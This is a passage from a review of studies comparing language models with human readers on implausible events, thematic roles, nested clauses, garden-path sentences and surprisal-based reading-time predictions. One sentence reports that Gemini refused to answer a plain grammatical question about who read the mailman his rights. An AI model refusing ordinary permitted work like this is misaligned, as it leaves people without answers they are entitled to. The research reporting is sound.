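- "medication" is impossible but related.
- "stamp" is impossible and unrelated.

They tested 35 base models on 154 English pairs for each comparison. (The paper's table of results lists 40 models.) All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest has 14 billion parameters. Averaging the 40 results gives the percentage of pairs in which the possible ending had the higher probability:

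| Possible ending | Against a related impossible word ("medication") | Against an unrelated impossible word ("stamp") |
|---|---|---|
| Typical, related ("doctor") | 93 | 99 |
| Unusual, related ("patient") | 75 | 95 |
| Unusual, unrelated ("guest") | 32 | 78 |

When the two endings were equally related to the sentence, as with "patient" and "medication" or "guest" and "stamp", the models were right about three quarters of the time, so they are sensitive to impossibility. But relatedness outweighs impossibility when the two conflict. In about two thirds of such pairs, the models gave a higher probability to the related but impossible ending, such as "medication", than to the less related but possible one, such as "guest". No model reached 50 per cent correct. Llama 3.1 8B (2024) scored 31 per cent, and Gemma 2 9B (2024) scored lowest, at 17 per cent.

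Another pair shows how this happens. "The car was given a parking ticket by the brake" differs from the version with "explorer" in one word. If c stands for everything before that word, the difference between the two sentences' log-probabilities is almost entirely:

log P(brake | c) − log P(explorer | c)

(A small remainder comes from the full stop.) The model is therefore predicting the next word in a text about cars and parking tickets. Such texts mention brakes fairly often and explorers almost never. Relatedness usually helps predict the next word, because typical endings like "doctor" are also related to their contexts.

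The scoring also ignores the size of the difference. Suppose "brake" has a probability of 0.00004 and "explorer" 0.00001. Both words are very improbable, but this counts as a full error, just as it would if "brake" were a thousand times more probable than "explorer". An accuracy of 32 per cent shows that the models usually give the related word a higher probability than the plausible one, but not that they treat brakes as likely to write parking tickets.

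Michaelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in a smaller Mandarin test with 57 pairs per comparison. Averaged over the 25 models trained on Mandarin, accuracy was 81 per cent when typical events were compared with related impossible ones, and 34 per cent when unusual, unrelated events were compared with related impossible ones. When neither word was related, accuracy was 55 per cent, much lower than in English. The materials may partly explain this. One pair compares a student who "hung" a maths problem with one who "restrained" it, and it isn't obvious that only the first is possible. The English sentences had been rated for plausibility in an earlier experiment, but the source of the Mandarin sentences reports no such check.

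Larger models and more training did not remove the effect. The Pythia models (2023) range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with versions saved throughout training. Over the course of training, Pythia 6.9B's accuracy in comparing typical events with related impossible ones rose from 45 to 93 per cent, but its accuracy fell from 47 to 28 per cent when the possible events were unusual and unrelated. The model evidently learned which words go together faster than which events can happen.

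Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the problem may get worse as models train on more text, but their results for different model families do not consistently support this. Gemma 2 models did much worse than the first Gemma models, while Qwen2.5 models (2024) with between half a billion and 14 billion parameters scored between 34 and 40 per cent, with no clear trend by size. Neither these results nor the Pythia ones show what much larger models would do.

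### Early responses and considered judgements

People's early responses follow relatedness too. In 2012, Ross Metusalem and colleagues gave people a short story about a visit to an art museum, in which the narrator waited in a long "line", "painting" or "toothbrush". "Painting" and "toothbrush" are equally impossible, and people asked to complete the sentence were equally unlikely to offer either. But "painting" produced a smaller N400 than "toothbrush", as a more predictable word would. In 2022, Michaelov and Benjamin Bergen found that language models also gave "painting" a higher probability than "toothbrush".

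The parallel is even closer for the Mandarin sentences, which come from Chow and Phillips's role-reversal experiments, where the N400 was slow to reflect who did what. Models often gave a higher probability to reversals of sensible events, such as "The student baffled the math problem," than to possible but unrelated events. A model built to predict the N400 might well do the same.

This is a good defence of such models as accounts of early prediction, but it doesn't extend to people's final interpretations. People rated the impossible English sentences significantly less plausible than the possible ones. Someone who briefly finds "brake" easy to process still doesn't conclude that a brake wrote a parking ticket. Comparing a model's probabilities with people's forced choices therefore risks comparing an early response with a late one.

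Probability also doesn't distinguish between the different ways a sentence can be odd. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models' surprisal on grammatical sentences and several kinds of deviant ones. Semantically odd sentences consistently had higher surprisal than ungrammatical ones.

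A single likelihood score loses information about people's judgements too. *Shades of Zero*, a 2025 study of impossible and inconceivable events, found that people rate the likelihood of both as close to zero, yet can tell them apart when asked to classify them. For example, chilling a drink using fire is impossible because it breaks a law of nature, while chilling a drink using yesterday is inconceivable because yesterday isn't something anyone could use.

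Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for these distinctions inside the models. A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. The researchers took the hidden state h at the final full stop of each sentence. For pairs of sentences from two categories, such as probable (p) and impossible (q), they averaged the differences:

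v = (1/n) Σ [h(pᵢ) − h(qᵢ)]

The result, v, is a direction in the space of hidden states. To classify a new pair, the researchers multiplied each sentence's hidden state by v, number by number, and added up the products. They labeled the sentence with the higher total as the probable one. They found the directions using one dataset and tested them on three others, including the English sentences that Michaelov and colleagues used.

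In models with at least 2 billion parameters from the Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families (all 2024), these directions separated the categories at least as well as sentence probability did, and often much better. This was also true for pairs in which relatedness and possibility conflicted. The directions for inconceivable events came from sentences with an abstract noun in the wrong place, such as baking a cake inside a sigh, but they also worked for sentences about laptops buying teachers, so they can't just reflect whether the subject is inanimate.

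The comparison isn't quite even, because Lepori and colleagues used labelled examples to find each direction, while the probability test uses none. Information in a hidden state may also have little effect on what the model writes, although the researchers report preliminary evidence that changing the hidden states along these directions changes the output. Still, the results suggest that the larger models in the parking-ticket test had learned the difference, but that other influences on the next word outweighed it.

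The first distinction to appear in the models was between inconceivable events and all others, and the last was between improbable and impossible events. Young children also struggle with that last distinction.

### Who did what to whom

Judging whether a boy is likely to tutor a nanny requires getting the thematic roles right. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, removed the help that plausibility usually gives by using events that are about equally likely in either direction. They started with 94 sentences like "The lawyer saved the author" and compared each with several variants, including these two:

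- The author was saved by the lawyer. (same roles, different grammar)
- The author saved the lawyer. (reversed roles, same grammar)

They tested BERT (2018), GPT-2 Small (2019), and Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B (both 2023). For each sentence, they took a hidden state and calculated its cosine similarity with that of the original:

similarity(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In all four models, the sentence with reversed roles was closer to the original than the passive with the same meaning was. The 117 people who rated the sentences' similarity judged the passive to be more like the original than the role-reversed sentence was, and about as similar to it as an active paraphrase with the same roles.

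The measure depends on what takes up most of a hidden state, which may be grammar and word order even if the state also encodes the roles. Denning and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment to look for the roles. They wrote 1,200 sentences about giving, such as "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man", in 12 grammatical structures. They trained a simple classifier to decide whether two sentences had the same giver and recipient, then tested it on structures left out of its training.

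With hidden states as input, accuracy was mostly below 60 per cent (guessing would give 50). The best layer of GPT-2 did slightly better on average, but its accuracy ranged from 32 to 99.5 per cent depending on which structures the researchers held out.

Attention heads, which determine how much each word's representation draws on each of the other words, gave a clearer result. Using one head in BERT, the classifier reached 79 per cent accuracy, and it did about as well whether the two sentences had similar or very different grammar. In most structures, this head's attention from the verb was stronger to the agent than to the recipient. The researchers could test only BERT this way, because their method needed attention to run both forwards and backwards through the sentence.

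About 70 per cent of people gave higher similarity ratings to the pairs with matching roles. That figure doesn't measure how often people can identify the giver, so the 79 per cent doesn't show that BERT did better than people. The experiments do show that people treat the roles as central to what a sentence means, while in these models the roles are available but have little influence on the overall representation. The roles must still have some influence on the output, because otherwise the models that Kauf and colleagues tested could not have got three quarters or more of the nanny pairs right.

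### When the grammar gets harder

In short sentences, grammar usually makes the roles easy to find. Nested relative clauses make it much harder, so a reader or a model may be more tempted to fall back on plausibility. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, built a test called CenterBench from sentences like these:

- The cat that the dog chased meowed.
- The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over.

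The verbs come in the reverse order of their subjects. In the second sentence, the truck hit the car, the car bumped the bicycle, and the bicycle fell over. Each CenterBench sentence has one to six nested clauses, and there are 30 plausible and 30 implausible sentences at each level. The researchers wrote the implausible ones by giving each noun verbs that suit another noun, so a doctor might patrol and a lawyer might diagnose. They asked 9,720 questions about the 360 sentences.

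Three models, DeepSeek-V3 (2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash (both 2025), averaged about 80 per cent accuracy at the first level and between 24 and 52 per cent at the sixth. Plausibility made little difference at first, but the gap between plausible and implausible sentences grew to more than nine points. The gap was much larger for simple questions about who did what. The table gives Claude's accuracy on those questions with and without extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

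| Nested clauses | Plausible (%) | Implausible (%) | Plausible, with thinking (%) | Implausible, with thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 | 95.4 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| 2 | 88.4 | 81.8 | 99.5 | 93.4 |
| 4 | 87.0 | 53.0 | 97.4 | 93.4 |
| 6 | 80.9 | 43.0 | 94.6 | 91.9 |

At the sixth level, thinking shrank a gap of 38 points to 3. Madhusudan and colleagues put more emphasis on the failures that remain. Gemini, for example, refused to say who read the mailman his rights, although grammatically it was the teacher. Claude's results suggest that a model can often work out the grammar if it can think first, and relies more on plausibility when it has to answer at once. But thinking helped Gemini and DeepSeek more on the plausible sentences, so this doesn't hold for all three models.

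Plausibility may not account for the whole gap. The plausible and implausible sentences have the same structure but different nouns and verbs. The verbs in a typical implausible sentence, "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted", are rarer and harder to separate than "chased meowed". The gap was also under two points on questions such as "What did the entity that was chased do?", although a model that did not use grammar should do badly on these when the sentence is implausible. A fairer test would use the same words in both versions, as the nanny pairs do.

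The pattern reversed for questions about the consequences of an entity's involvement, where the models answered 20 per cent correctly on implausible sentences and 15 per cent on plausible ones. Madhusudan and colleagues think that familiar events mislead the models here. But accuracy this low may simply mean that the models misinterpreted what sort of answer was required, particularly as the expected answer was sometimes "none".

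The human comparison is too small to support firm conclusions. Twenty-four volunteers each read one sentence, and there was only one sentence for each combination of nesting level and plausibility, up to level four. Their accuracy on plausible sentences fell from 83 per cent to 39 by the third level, then rose to 72 at the fourth, which probably reflects the particular sentences and readers more than the nesting.

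Instructions also affect such comparisons. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews tests of whether models choose the right singular or plural verb in nested clauses. In 2022, versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa fell below chance when three extra words separated an embedded noun from its verb. Andrew Lampinen then pointed out that people in these experiments receive instructions, and he gave two versions of Chinchilla (2022) two worked examples before testing them. Even the smaller version did at least as well as people. Models may therefore fail on nested sentences partly because the task is unfamiliar.

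### Asking newer models to judge

Newer models do well when researchers simply ask them how plausible an event is. *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026) used sets of four sentences that differ only in who does something. In one set, a goalkeeper, a referee, an ice hockey player or a ballerina catches a football by hand on the pitch. The researchers meant these to be clearly plausible, somewhat plausible, somewhat implausible and clearly implausible, in that order.

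Eight psycholinguistics students sorted 120 such sentences into the four categories. Agreement between pairs of students averaged 0.529 on Cohen's kappa. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, set to reason at length, agreed with the students at 0.530. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also agreed with them closely enough to pass the researchers' test for replacing a human rater, but the other four models, all smaller and open, did not.

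Events near the boundary were still difficult, and the best model classified only 57 per cent of the somewhat implausible ones correctly. The students also disagreed most about these, so some of the errors may be on events with no clearly right answer. Kauf and colleagues found a much more serious problem, because models often didn't match people's judgements even when people agreed, for example that nannies tutor boys more often than boys tutor nannies.

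But these results don't show that newer models have stopped relying on relatedness. The instructions to the models define a somewhat implausible agent as one who shares at least two features with the plausible one, such as setting, tools or actions. An ice hockey player has more in common with a goalkeeper than a ballerina does. A model that ranked the four people only by how closely they relate to football would therefore put them in roughly the right order. The parking-ticket sentences are harder because the related word is the wrong answer.

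## Do garden-path sentences mislead models as they mislead people?

"The nanny tutored the boy" has the same grammatical analysis from beginning to end. It can show what a model has learned about events, but not whether plausibility can lead the model to a wrong analysis. Researchers test that with garden-path sentences. They compare people's and models' answers to questions about these sentences, and check whether surprisal rises where people slow down.

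### The deer, the child and the dog

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, asked people and models the same questions about the same sentences. They started from Christianson's finding that readers of "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" often come away believing that the man hunted the deer, and varied three features:

- **Clause order.** "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted" has the same meaning but no garden path.
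- **Plausibility.** In half of the "hunted" sentences, an unlikely object such as "the child" replaces "the deer".
- **Verb type.** Some sentences use a verb that, like "dressed", needs no object. In "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", the boy washed himself.

They asked two questions about each of 228 sentences. One, such as "Did the deer run into the woods?", checked basic understanding. The other, such as "Did the man hunt the deer?", was the critical question, and answering "yes" counted as an error. Ten native English speakers answered each of the 456 sentence-question pairs, and each person saw only one pair. The words appeared one at a time, two per second. Failing to answer within five seconds also counted as an error.

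People got 95.4 per cent of the simple questions right, but only 37.0 per cent of the critical ones. Changing the noun made more difference than changing the clause order. When the noun was a plausible object, people were right 13.3 per cent of the time after garden paths and 19.1 per cent after reordered sentences, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.065).

Christianson's students had answered "yes" only 28.6 per cent of the time after similar garden-path sentences. Part of the gap may be because those students could look back at what they had read, while these readers couldn't.

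The models came from the GPT-4, o1, Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and OLMo families, released in 2023 and 2024. Each prompt included a few worked examples without garden paths, and the researchers averaged the results over eight prompts. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview (2024), scored 78 per cent on the critical questions. The table gives the scores of four models.

| | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-4o (2024) | Qwen2.5 72B Instruct (2024) | o1-preview (2024) |
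|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hunted", plausible, garden path | 8.7 | 17.2 | 22.9 | 68.0 |
| "Hunted", plausible, reordered | 15.7 | 12.1 | 33.4 | 43.6 |
| "Hunted", implausible, garden path | 62.0 | 79.2 | 80.7 | 88.9 |
| "Hunted", implausible, reordered | 82.7 | 83.3 | 91.8 | 91.6 |
| "Washed", garden path | 22.3 | 38.4 | 50.5 | 91.7 |
| "Washed", reordered | 82.5 | 70.8 | 87.3 | 99.2 |

Like people, all four models did much better when the object was implausible, and better on "washed" than on plausible "hunted" sentences. Models of every size ranked the six conditions much as people did. Larger models agreed more closely with people about which individual sentences were hard, as measured by Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. Instruction tuning made little difference to this agreement. Training on more text increased the agreement for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model (2024), but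 not for the 1-billion-parameter version.

The OLMo results also show why a high score can mislead. Early in training, the larger model scored about 65 per cent in every condition, so its answers apparently depended on neither plausibility nor clause order. Near the end of training, it scored only between 14 and 33 per cent, but the differences between conditions were closer to people's.

These models process text from left to right, so what they compute at "the deer" can't depend on "ran", and any correction has to happen at later words. Amouyal and colleagues find it surprising that models have trouble at all, since they receive the whole sentence and the question at once, but left-to-right processing makes the trouble less surprising.

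### Is "yes" a mistake?

Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge that the accurate answer to "Did the man hunt the deer?" is "Not necessarily", but their participants could choose only yes or no. "Yes" is a sensible guess here, as it is for Harry and the steak, whereas "no" is the sensible guess for the child. A reader who analysed every sentence perfectly and then guessed sensibly would therefore get a low score and show a large effect of plausibility.

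The reordered sentences suggest how common such guesses are. They contain no garden path, but people still failed to answer "no" 81 per cent of the time when the noun was plausible. Garden paths raised that rate by only six points. On the same reordered sentences, o1-preview scored 44 per cent, compared with 68 per cent on the garden paths. Nearly four fifths of its errors came from plausible "hunted" sentences, which don't settle the answer, so its overall score of 78 per cent probably understates how well it understood the sentences.

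The "washed" sentences are a fairer test because the correct answer is "no". Reordering the clauses multiplied people's odds of answering correctly by about 4.5, compared with 1.6 for the plausible "hunted" sentences. Clause order also had a large effect on most models. GPT-4's score was 60 points lower on garden paths than on reordered sentences, while o1-preview's was less than eight points lower. Garden paths do mislead models, but o1-preview, the best model of 2024, mostly recovered.

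The "washed" sentences all have plausible objects, such as a boy and a dog, so the experiment never tests the effect of plausibility on questions that the sentence answers.

A paraphrasing task partly fills this gap. Amouyal and colleagues asked models to split each sentence in two, as in "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." They counted a paraphrase as wrong if "deer" appeared in the same sentence as "hunted". Nearly all the models were right more than 90 per cent of the time on reordered sentences, including the plausible ones that had often drawn a "yes" from them. This supports the idea that many of those answers were inferences about the event. However, a model can also split a reordered sentence by just cutting it at "while".

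Every model had more trouble splitting the garden-path sentences, but did best on those with implausible nouns, so a semantic cue may help a model find the boundary between the clauses. Amouyal and colleagues suggest instead that "The man hunted the child" is so unusual that models tend not to write it. The paraphrases alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

A model's answers to the critical question predicted its paraphrases only moderately well. When a model paraphrased one sentence correctly and another wrongly, it had given "no" a higher probability for the one it paraphrased correctly about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The two tasks evidently measure overlapping but different things. Images from OpenAI's DALL-E 3 (2023) showed a similar pattern. The model drew the man hunting the deer more often after a garden-path sentence than after a reordered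 one, and drew such scenes less often when the object was implausible.

### Seven difficult structures

*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, covers newer models and more kinds of sentence. It tested 31 models on four types of garden path and three other difficult structures. Each sentence had an easier control, such as "The chef which was hired last month worked overtime" for the fourth example in the table. OpenAI doesn't let users turn off GPT-5's reasoning, so the researchers compared low and high reasoning effort. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The high-effort figures are calculated from the reported gains.

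| Difficult sentence | People | GPT-5 (2025), low effort | GPT-5, low effort, control sentence | GPT-5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods | 13.3 | 32 | 27 | 87 |
| The policeman saw the lights were off | 29.7 | 45 | 53 | 92 |
| The complex houses married soldiers | 18.5 | 45 | 80 | 81 |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime | 41.7 | 65 | 98 | 94 |
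| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored | 28.0 | 83 | 94 | 82 |
| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat | 32.3 | 98 | 95 | 98 |
| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain | 36.9 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

(In the third sentence, "houses" is the verb: a housing complex provides homes for married soldiers.)

At low effort, GPT-5 averaged 46.8 per cent on the garden paths and 93.7 per cent on the other structures. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that models have plenty of working memory, which helps with nested clauses, but have trouble discarding a wrong interpretation. The control sentences make this explanation less convincing. GPT-5 did even worse on the deer sentences when there was no garden path. It also got only 53 per cent right on sentences like "The policeman saw that the lights were off", where the expected answer to "Did the policeman see the lights?"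 is "no". That answer is strange, because someone who sees that the lights are off has usually seen the lights.

The complex and chef sentences are better evidence of a garden-path effect, because GPT-5 handled their controls well and then dropped by 35 and 33 points on the difficult versions. High reasoning effort removed most or all of the drop on the chef sentences and raised the score on the complex sentences to that of their low-effort controls. Across the four garden paths, GPT-5 averaged about 88 per cent at high effort, so the often-quoted 46.8 per cent is GPT-5's score when it reasons very little. However, more reasoning lowered the average score of Qwen3 0.6B (2025) by about 26 points.

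In the head-injury sentence, the plausible meaning conflicts with the grammar. People chose the literal meaning 28 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o (2024) 32 per cent. GPT-4.1 and o3 (both 2025) chose it 63 and 64 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 83 per cent. On this structure, OpenAI's newer models follow the grammar more often and so respond less like people.

This fits the study's main conclusion that models of intermediate strength match people's error patterns best. Weak models do badly on both the difficult sentence and its control, while very strong ones do well on both. For sentences like the one about the banker, Qwen3 0.6B scored 52 per cent on the difficult version and 51 on the control. Qwen3 8B scored 77 and 87, doing worse on the difficult version as people do, and GPT-5 scored 100 on both. The strength a model needs to show the human pattern varies between structures.

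The deer sentences don't fit this explanation. GPT-5's scores of 32 and 27 per cent are too low for a model that finds both versions easy. More probably, it infers from both that the man hunted the deer. Amouyal and colleagues also found more exceptions to their rule for this structure than for any other, and attribute them to the small difference in people's performance on the two versions.

Larger models also came closer to people's ranking of the seven structures by difficulty. The highest correlation was 0.93, for o4-mini (2025), but with only seven structures, a shift in two or three scores can change the ranking considerably.

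Another possible measure of difficulty is how much a model writes before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined the reasoning text of DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025). The model wrote more about garden-path sentences and comparative illusions than about controls. A comparative illusion, such as "More people have been to Russia than I have", sounds acceptable but has no coherent meaning. The model also wrote long, repetitive reasoning about simple control sentences, which people understand at once. Length therefore partly tracks human difficulty, but it also reflects the model's tendency to go back over problems it has already considered.

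### Why surprisal gets the direction right and the size wrong

Answers to questions can't show where in a sentence the trouble occurred. For that, researchers compare surprisal with reading times. Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, collected self-paced reading times from 2,000 people. Their garden paths include these three types, with the words that remove the ambiguity in brackets:

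- The girl (who was) fed the lamb remained calm …
- When the girl attacked(,) the lamb remained calm …
- The girl found (that) the lamb remained calm …

There were 24 sentences of each type, closely matched in wording, and between 220 and 440 people read each one. Most earlier experiments could estimate only the average effect for a type of sentence, but a dataset this large can also show which individual sentences are hard.

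Huang and colleagues tested the theory that a word's processing difficulty is proportional to its surprisal. If so, each bit of surprisal should add the same amount of processing time in any sentence. They estimated that amount from ordinary sentences in the same experiment, then used it to predict the garden-path slowdowns.

GPT-2 (2019) gets the direction right because "remained" is less probable after "The girl fed the lamb" than after "The girl who was fed the lamb". The probability of the next word w is an average over the possible readings s of the words so far, weighted by the probability of each reading:

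P(w) = Σₛ P(s) × P(w | s)

If the wrong reading almost never allows "remained", nearly all of the word's probability comes from the right reading. Its surprisal is then higher than in the control by about −log₂ P(right reading). For example, if the right reading has a probability of 1/16, the surprisal is about 4 bits higher.

Four bits is also about the average difference GPT-2 gives for sentences like the one about the girl and the lamb. At roughly 2 milliseconds per bit, this difference predicts a slowdown of 8 milliseconds over "remained" and the two words after it. People slowed down by more than 300 milliseconds. Predicting that at the same rate would require 150 bits of extra surprisal, which would make the words less probable by a factor of more than 10⁴⁵.

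Huang and colleagues' models also failed to rank the three types correctly. People slow down most after "fed", less after "attacked" and least after "found". The models explained only part of the variation between individual sentences.

The same arithmetic can estimate how a semantic cue affects surprisal and reading time. In McRae and colleagues' completion task, people treated "The cop arrested" as the start of a relative clause 1.0 per cent of the time and "The crook arrested" 22.4 per cent. If these percentages stand for the probability of the correct reading, changing "cop" to "crook" lowers surprisal by about 4.5 bits, or 9 milliseconds at 2 milliseconds per bit. In the reading experiment, the garden path slowed readers by about 25 milliseconds less with "crook" than with "cop". This rough comparison across two experiments suggests that surprisal may predict the effect of a semantic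 cue less badly than it predicts the garden path itself.

Giving grammar more weight doesn't raise the predicted slowdowns to human levels. Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022), in *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty*, trained small recurrent networks to predict the next word and its supertag, a label for how the word combines with its neighbours. An unusual noun in an ordinary position, for example, has high word surprisal but low supertag surprisal. Using both kinds of surprisal generally increased the predicted slowdowns, but only by a few milliseconds, leaving them about ten times too small.

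### Where the missing time goes

In self-paced reading, people can't return to earlier words, so a single reading time reflects every kind of difficulty. Eye tracking can separate trials in which readers move on from those in which they look back. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked 368 people reading Huang's sentences and compared their eye movements with 409 sets of surprisal estimates from many kinds of model.

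When readers moved forward from the disambiguating word, surprisal predicted the slowdown fairly well. It did not explain how much more often they looked back, or how long they spent rereading. The pattern was similar for all 409 estimates, so the shortfall is probably not specific to GPT-2. Timkey and colleagues conclude that surprisal captures the routine work of building a structure, and that finding and repairing an error takes additional processing.

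Their result may help with the old dispute about "the evidence examined by the lawyer", where the benefit of an inanimate subject appeared mainly in the measure that excludes rereading. A semantic cue may therefore make the right continuation more expected without making repair much easier when readers still misread the sentence at first. Huang's sentences can't test this, because they don't systematically vary plausibility. The three other 2026 studies described below all use the same sentences, so their implications for semantic cues must be inferred.

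### Do models keep too many readings open?

A model might show too little surprise because it keeps the right reading when people have dropped it. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026) tested this in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* using recurrent neural network grammars. These networks predict words together with an explicit diagram of the sentence's structure, called a parse, so the researchers could limit how many parses a network kept at each word. They tried limits from 1 to 1,000.

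Tighter limits increased the predicted garden-path effects, which were largest when the network kept between 2 and 10 parses. When it kept only one, its parses were so poor that "remained" was about equally surprising in the garden path and the control. Even when the researchers removed every parse with the right reading, which forced the network to misread the sentence, the predicted slowdowns were far too small.

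This rules out the number of parses as the main problem. In the equation above, P(w | s) should be close to zero when s is the wrong parse, because "remained" is then ungrammatical. But the networks still gave the word too much probability. The garden-path results also conflict with those for ordinary sentences, whose reading times the networks predicted better when they kept more parses. A single fixed limit on how many parses a person keeps couldn't explain both results.

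If people kept only a few readings, a semantic cue could determine which ones they kept. They might keep the relative-clause reading of "arrested" after "the crook" but drop it after "the cop." A small difference in plausibility could then have a sudden effect. But a cue can't save more time than the garden path adds, and these networks predict only a small fraction of the human slowdown, so they would also underestimate any large benefit of a cue.

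### The cost of changing one's mind about structure

Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, measure how much a word changes the probabilities of different structures, leaving out the words that fill them. Their starting point is that surprisal can be divided into two parts:

surprisal = change in beliefs about structure + remaining surprisal of the word

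"The dog chased the cat" and "The dog chased the table" have the same structure, so their last words should change beliefs about structure by similar amounts. "Table" is more surprising because of its meaning.

To calculate the change, they fine-tuned RoBERTa (2019) to assign probabilities to all possible structures of a sentence while the later words were hidden. If q(t) is the probability of structure t before a word and p(t) its probability afterwards, the size of the update is:

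D(p, q) = 1/(α − 1) × log₂ Σₜ p(t) × (p(t)/q(t))^(α−1)

The number α controls how much weight goes to the structures whose probability rose most. When α is close to 1, the update is the first part of surprisal in the division above. For example, if there are only two structures and the right one rises from 5 to 95 per cent, the update is about 3.8 bits. If a semantic cue had already raised it to 25 per cent, the update would be only 1.6 bits.

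This was the only measure tested that ranked the three types of garden-path sentence correctly by difficulty. Ordinary surprisal predicted that the hardest type, with "fed", would be about as difficult as the easiest, with "found". Higher values of α brought the predicted slowdowns closer to people's, which suggests that readers are most sensitive to changes in the few most likely structures. But the predicted slowdowns were still too small, especially when the researchers estimated the slowdown per bit from ordinary sentences, as Huang and colleagues had done.

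The weakest result is for sentences of the same type, where Zhou and colleagues found that belief updates did not explain which sentences were harder and supertag surprisal generally did better. Semantic cues work at this level, because "the cop arrested" and "the crook arrested" have the same structure and differ only in the noun. Belief updates can in principle reflect such a cue, since the model processes the noun before it assigns probabilities to the structures, but they are unaffected by a difference in plausibility that leaves those probabilities unchanged. Noise may also hide some effects, because estimates of people's average slowdown are much less certain for individual sentences than for a whole type.

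### Training surprisal to fit

In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on people's reading times, whereas the other studies use existing models unchanged or train them on text. The researchers fine-tuned the model so that its surprisal better predicted reading times for some of Huang's garden-path sentences, then tested it on others with different ambiguous verbs and different disambiguating words. The table shows the share of the human slowdown that the smallest GPT-2 predicted at the word after "remained".

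| Garden path | Before fine-tuning (%) | After fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained … | 7 | 73 |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained … | 15 | 73 |
| The girl found the lamb remained … | 19 | 83 |

The fine-tuned model also ranked the three types correctly and predicted reading times for ordinary texts better than before. Training on one type helped with the others. When the model was trained only on sentences like the one with "fed", its predicted slowdown for "found" sentences rose from 9.6 to 51.5 milliseconds, so it had evidently learned more than a list of difficult verbs.

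These results show that a set of word probabilities can account for most of the slowdown. It is less clear whether those probabilities still describe what people expect. Fine-tuning made GPT-2 worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity (lower is better) from 53 to 80 on one collection of stories. A model trained to give high surprisal wherever people read slowly may simply build the time they spend on reanalysis into its probabilities.

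Yoshida and colleagues therefore checked whether their method could fit any kind of difficulty. People read "attacked" more slowly in "the reporter that the senator attacked" than in "the reporter that attacked the senator", and most researchers attribute this to memory. The best fine-tuned model captured only 22 per cent of the effect, and this fine-tuning usually made predictions for ordinary texts worse. The check is somewhat stricter than the garden-path test because it left out the surprisal of the preceding words, which the earlier predictions had used.

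The researchers also acknowledge that surprisal theory becomes almost impossible to disprove if there are no limits on how a model is trained, because someone can always look for another set of probabilities that fits. They suggest setting such limits, or requiring evidence that people represent the competing structures.

The eye-tracking results offer another way to test the fine-tuned model. If rereading accounts for most of the missing time, a model trained on the whole slowdown should predict too much difficulty in trials where readers don't reread. Yoshida and colleagues used only self-paced reading, which can't separate trials with rereading from trials without it.

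The fine-tuned model makes no clear prediction about semantic cues yet. In all three garden paths, the disambiguating word is a verb that doesn't fit the preferred analysis, and the model may have learned to give any such verb a high surprisal, however plausible the wrong reading was. Testing the model on McRae's sentences without further training could show whether it has. If it has learned to match people, it should predict more trouble at "was guilty" in the sentence about the cop than in the one about the crook.

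## Do models use world knowledge to attach relative clauses?

In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the verb "ran" rules out one reading, so a model can get the sentence right by grammar alone. In "The doctor met the son of the woman who had a beard", the relative clause can grammatically attach to either "son" or "woman". If a model answers that the son had the beard, it has either used world knowledge or simply tends to attach relative clauses to the first of the two nouns (high attachment). Researchers can tell these apart by changing the sentence so that world knowledge favors the other noun and checking whether the answer changes too.

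### Building MultiWho

Lee and colleagues wrote 96 sets of English sentences like the three about the beard. In each set, one sentence has no clear cue, one has a cue that favours the high noun ("the son of the woman") and one has a cue that favours the low noun ("the daughter of the man"). With versions in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish, the dataset has 1,728 sentences.

Several rules keep other information from determining which noun the relative clause attaches to. Both nouns are single words for people, which prevents effects of length and animacy. Nothing in the relative clause agrees with only one of the nouns in number or gender. The relation between the two people must also be believable, which excludes phrases like "the firefighter of the baby".

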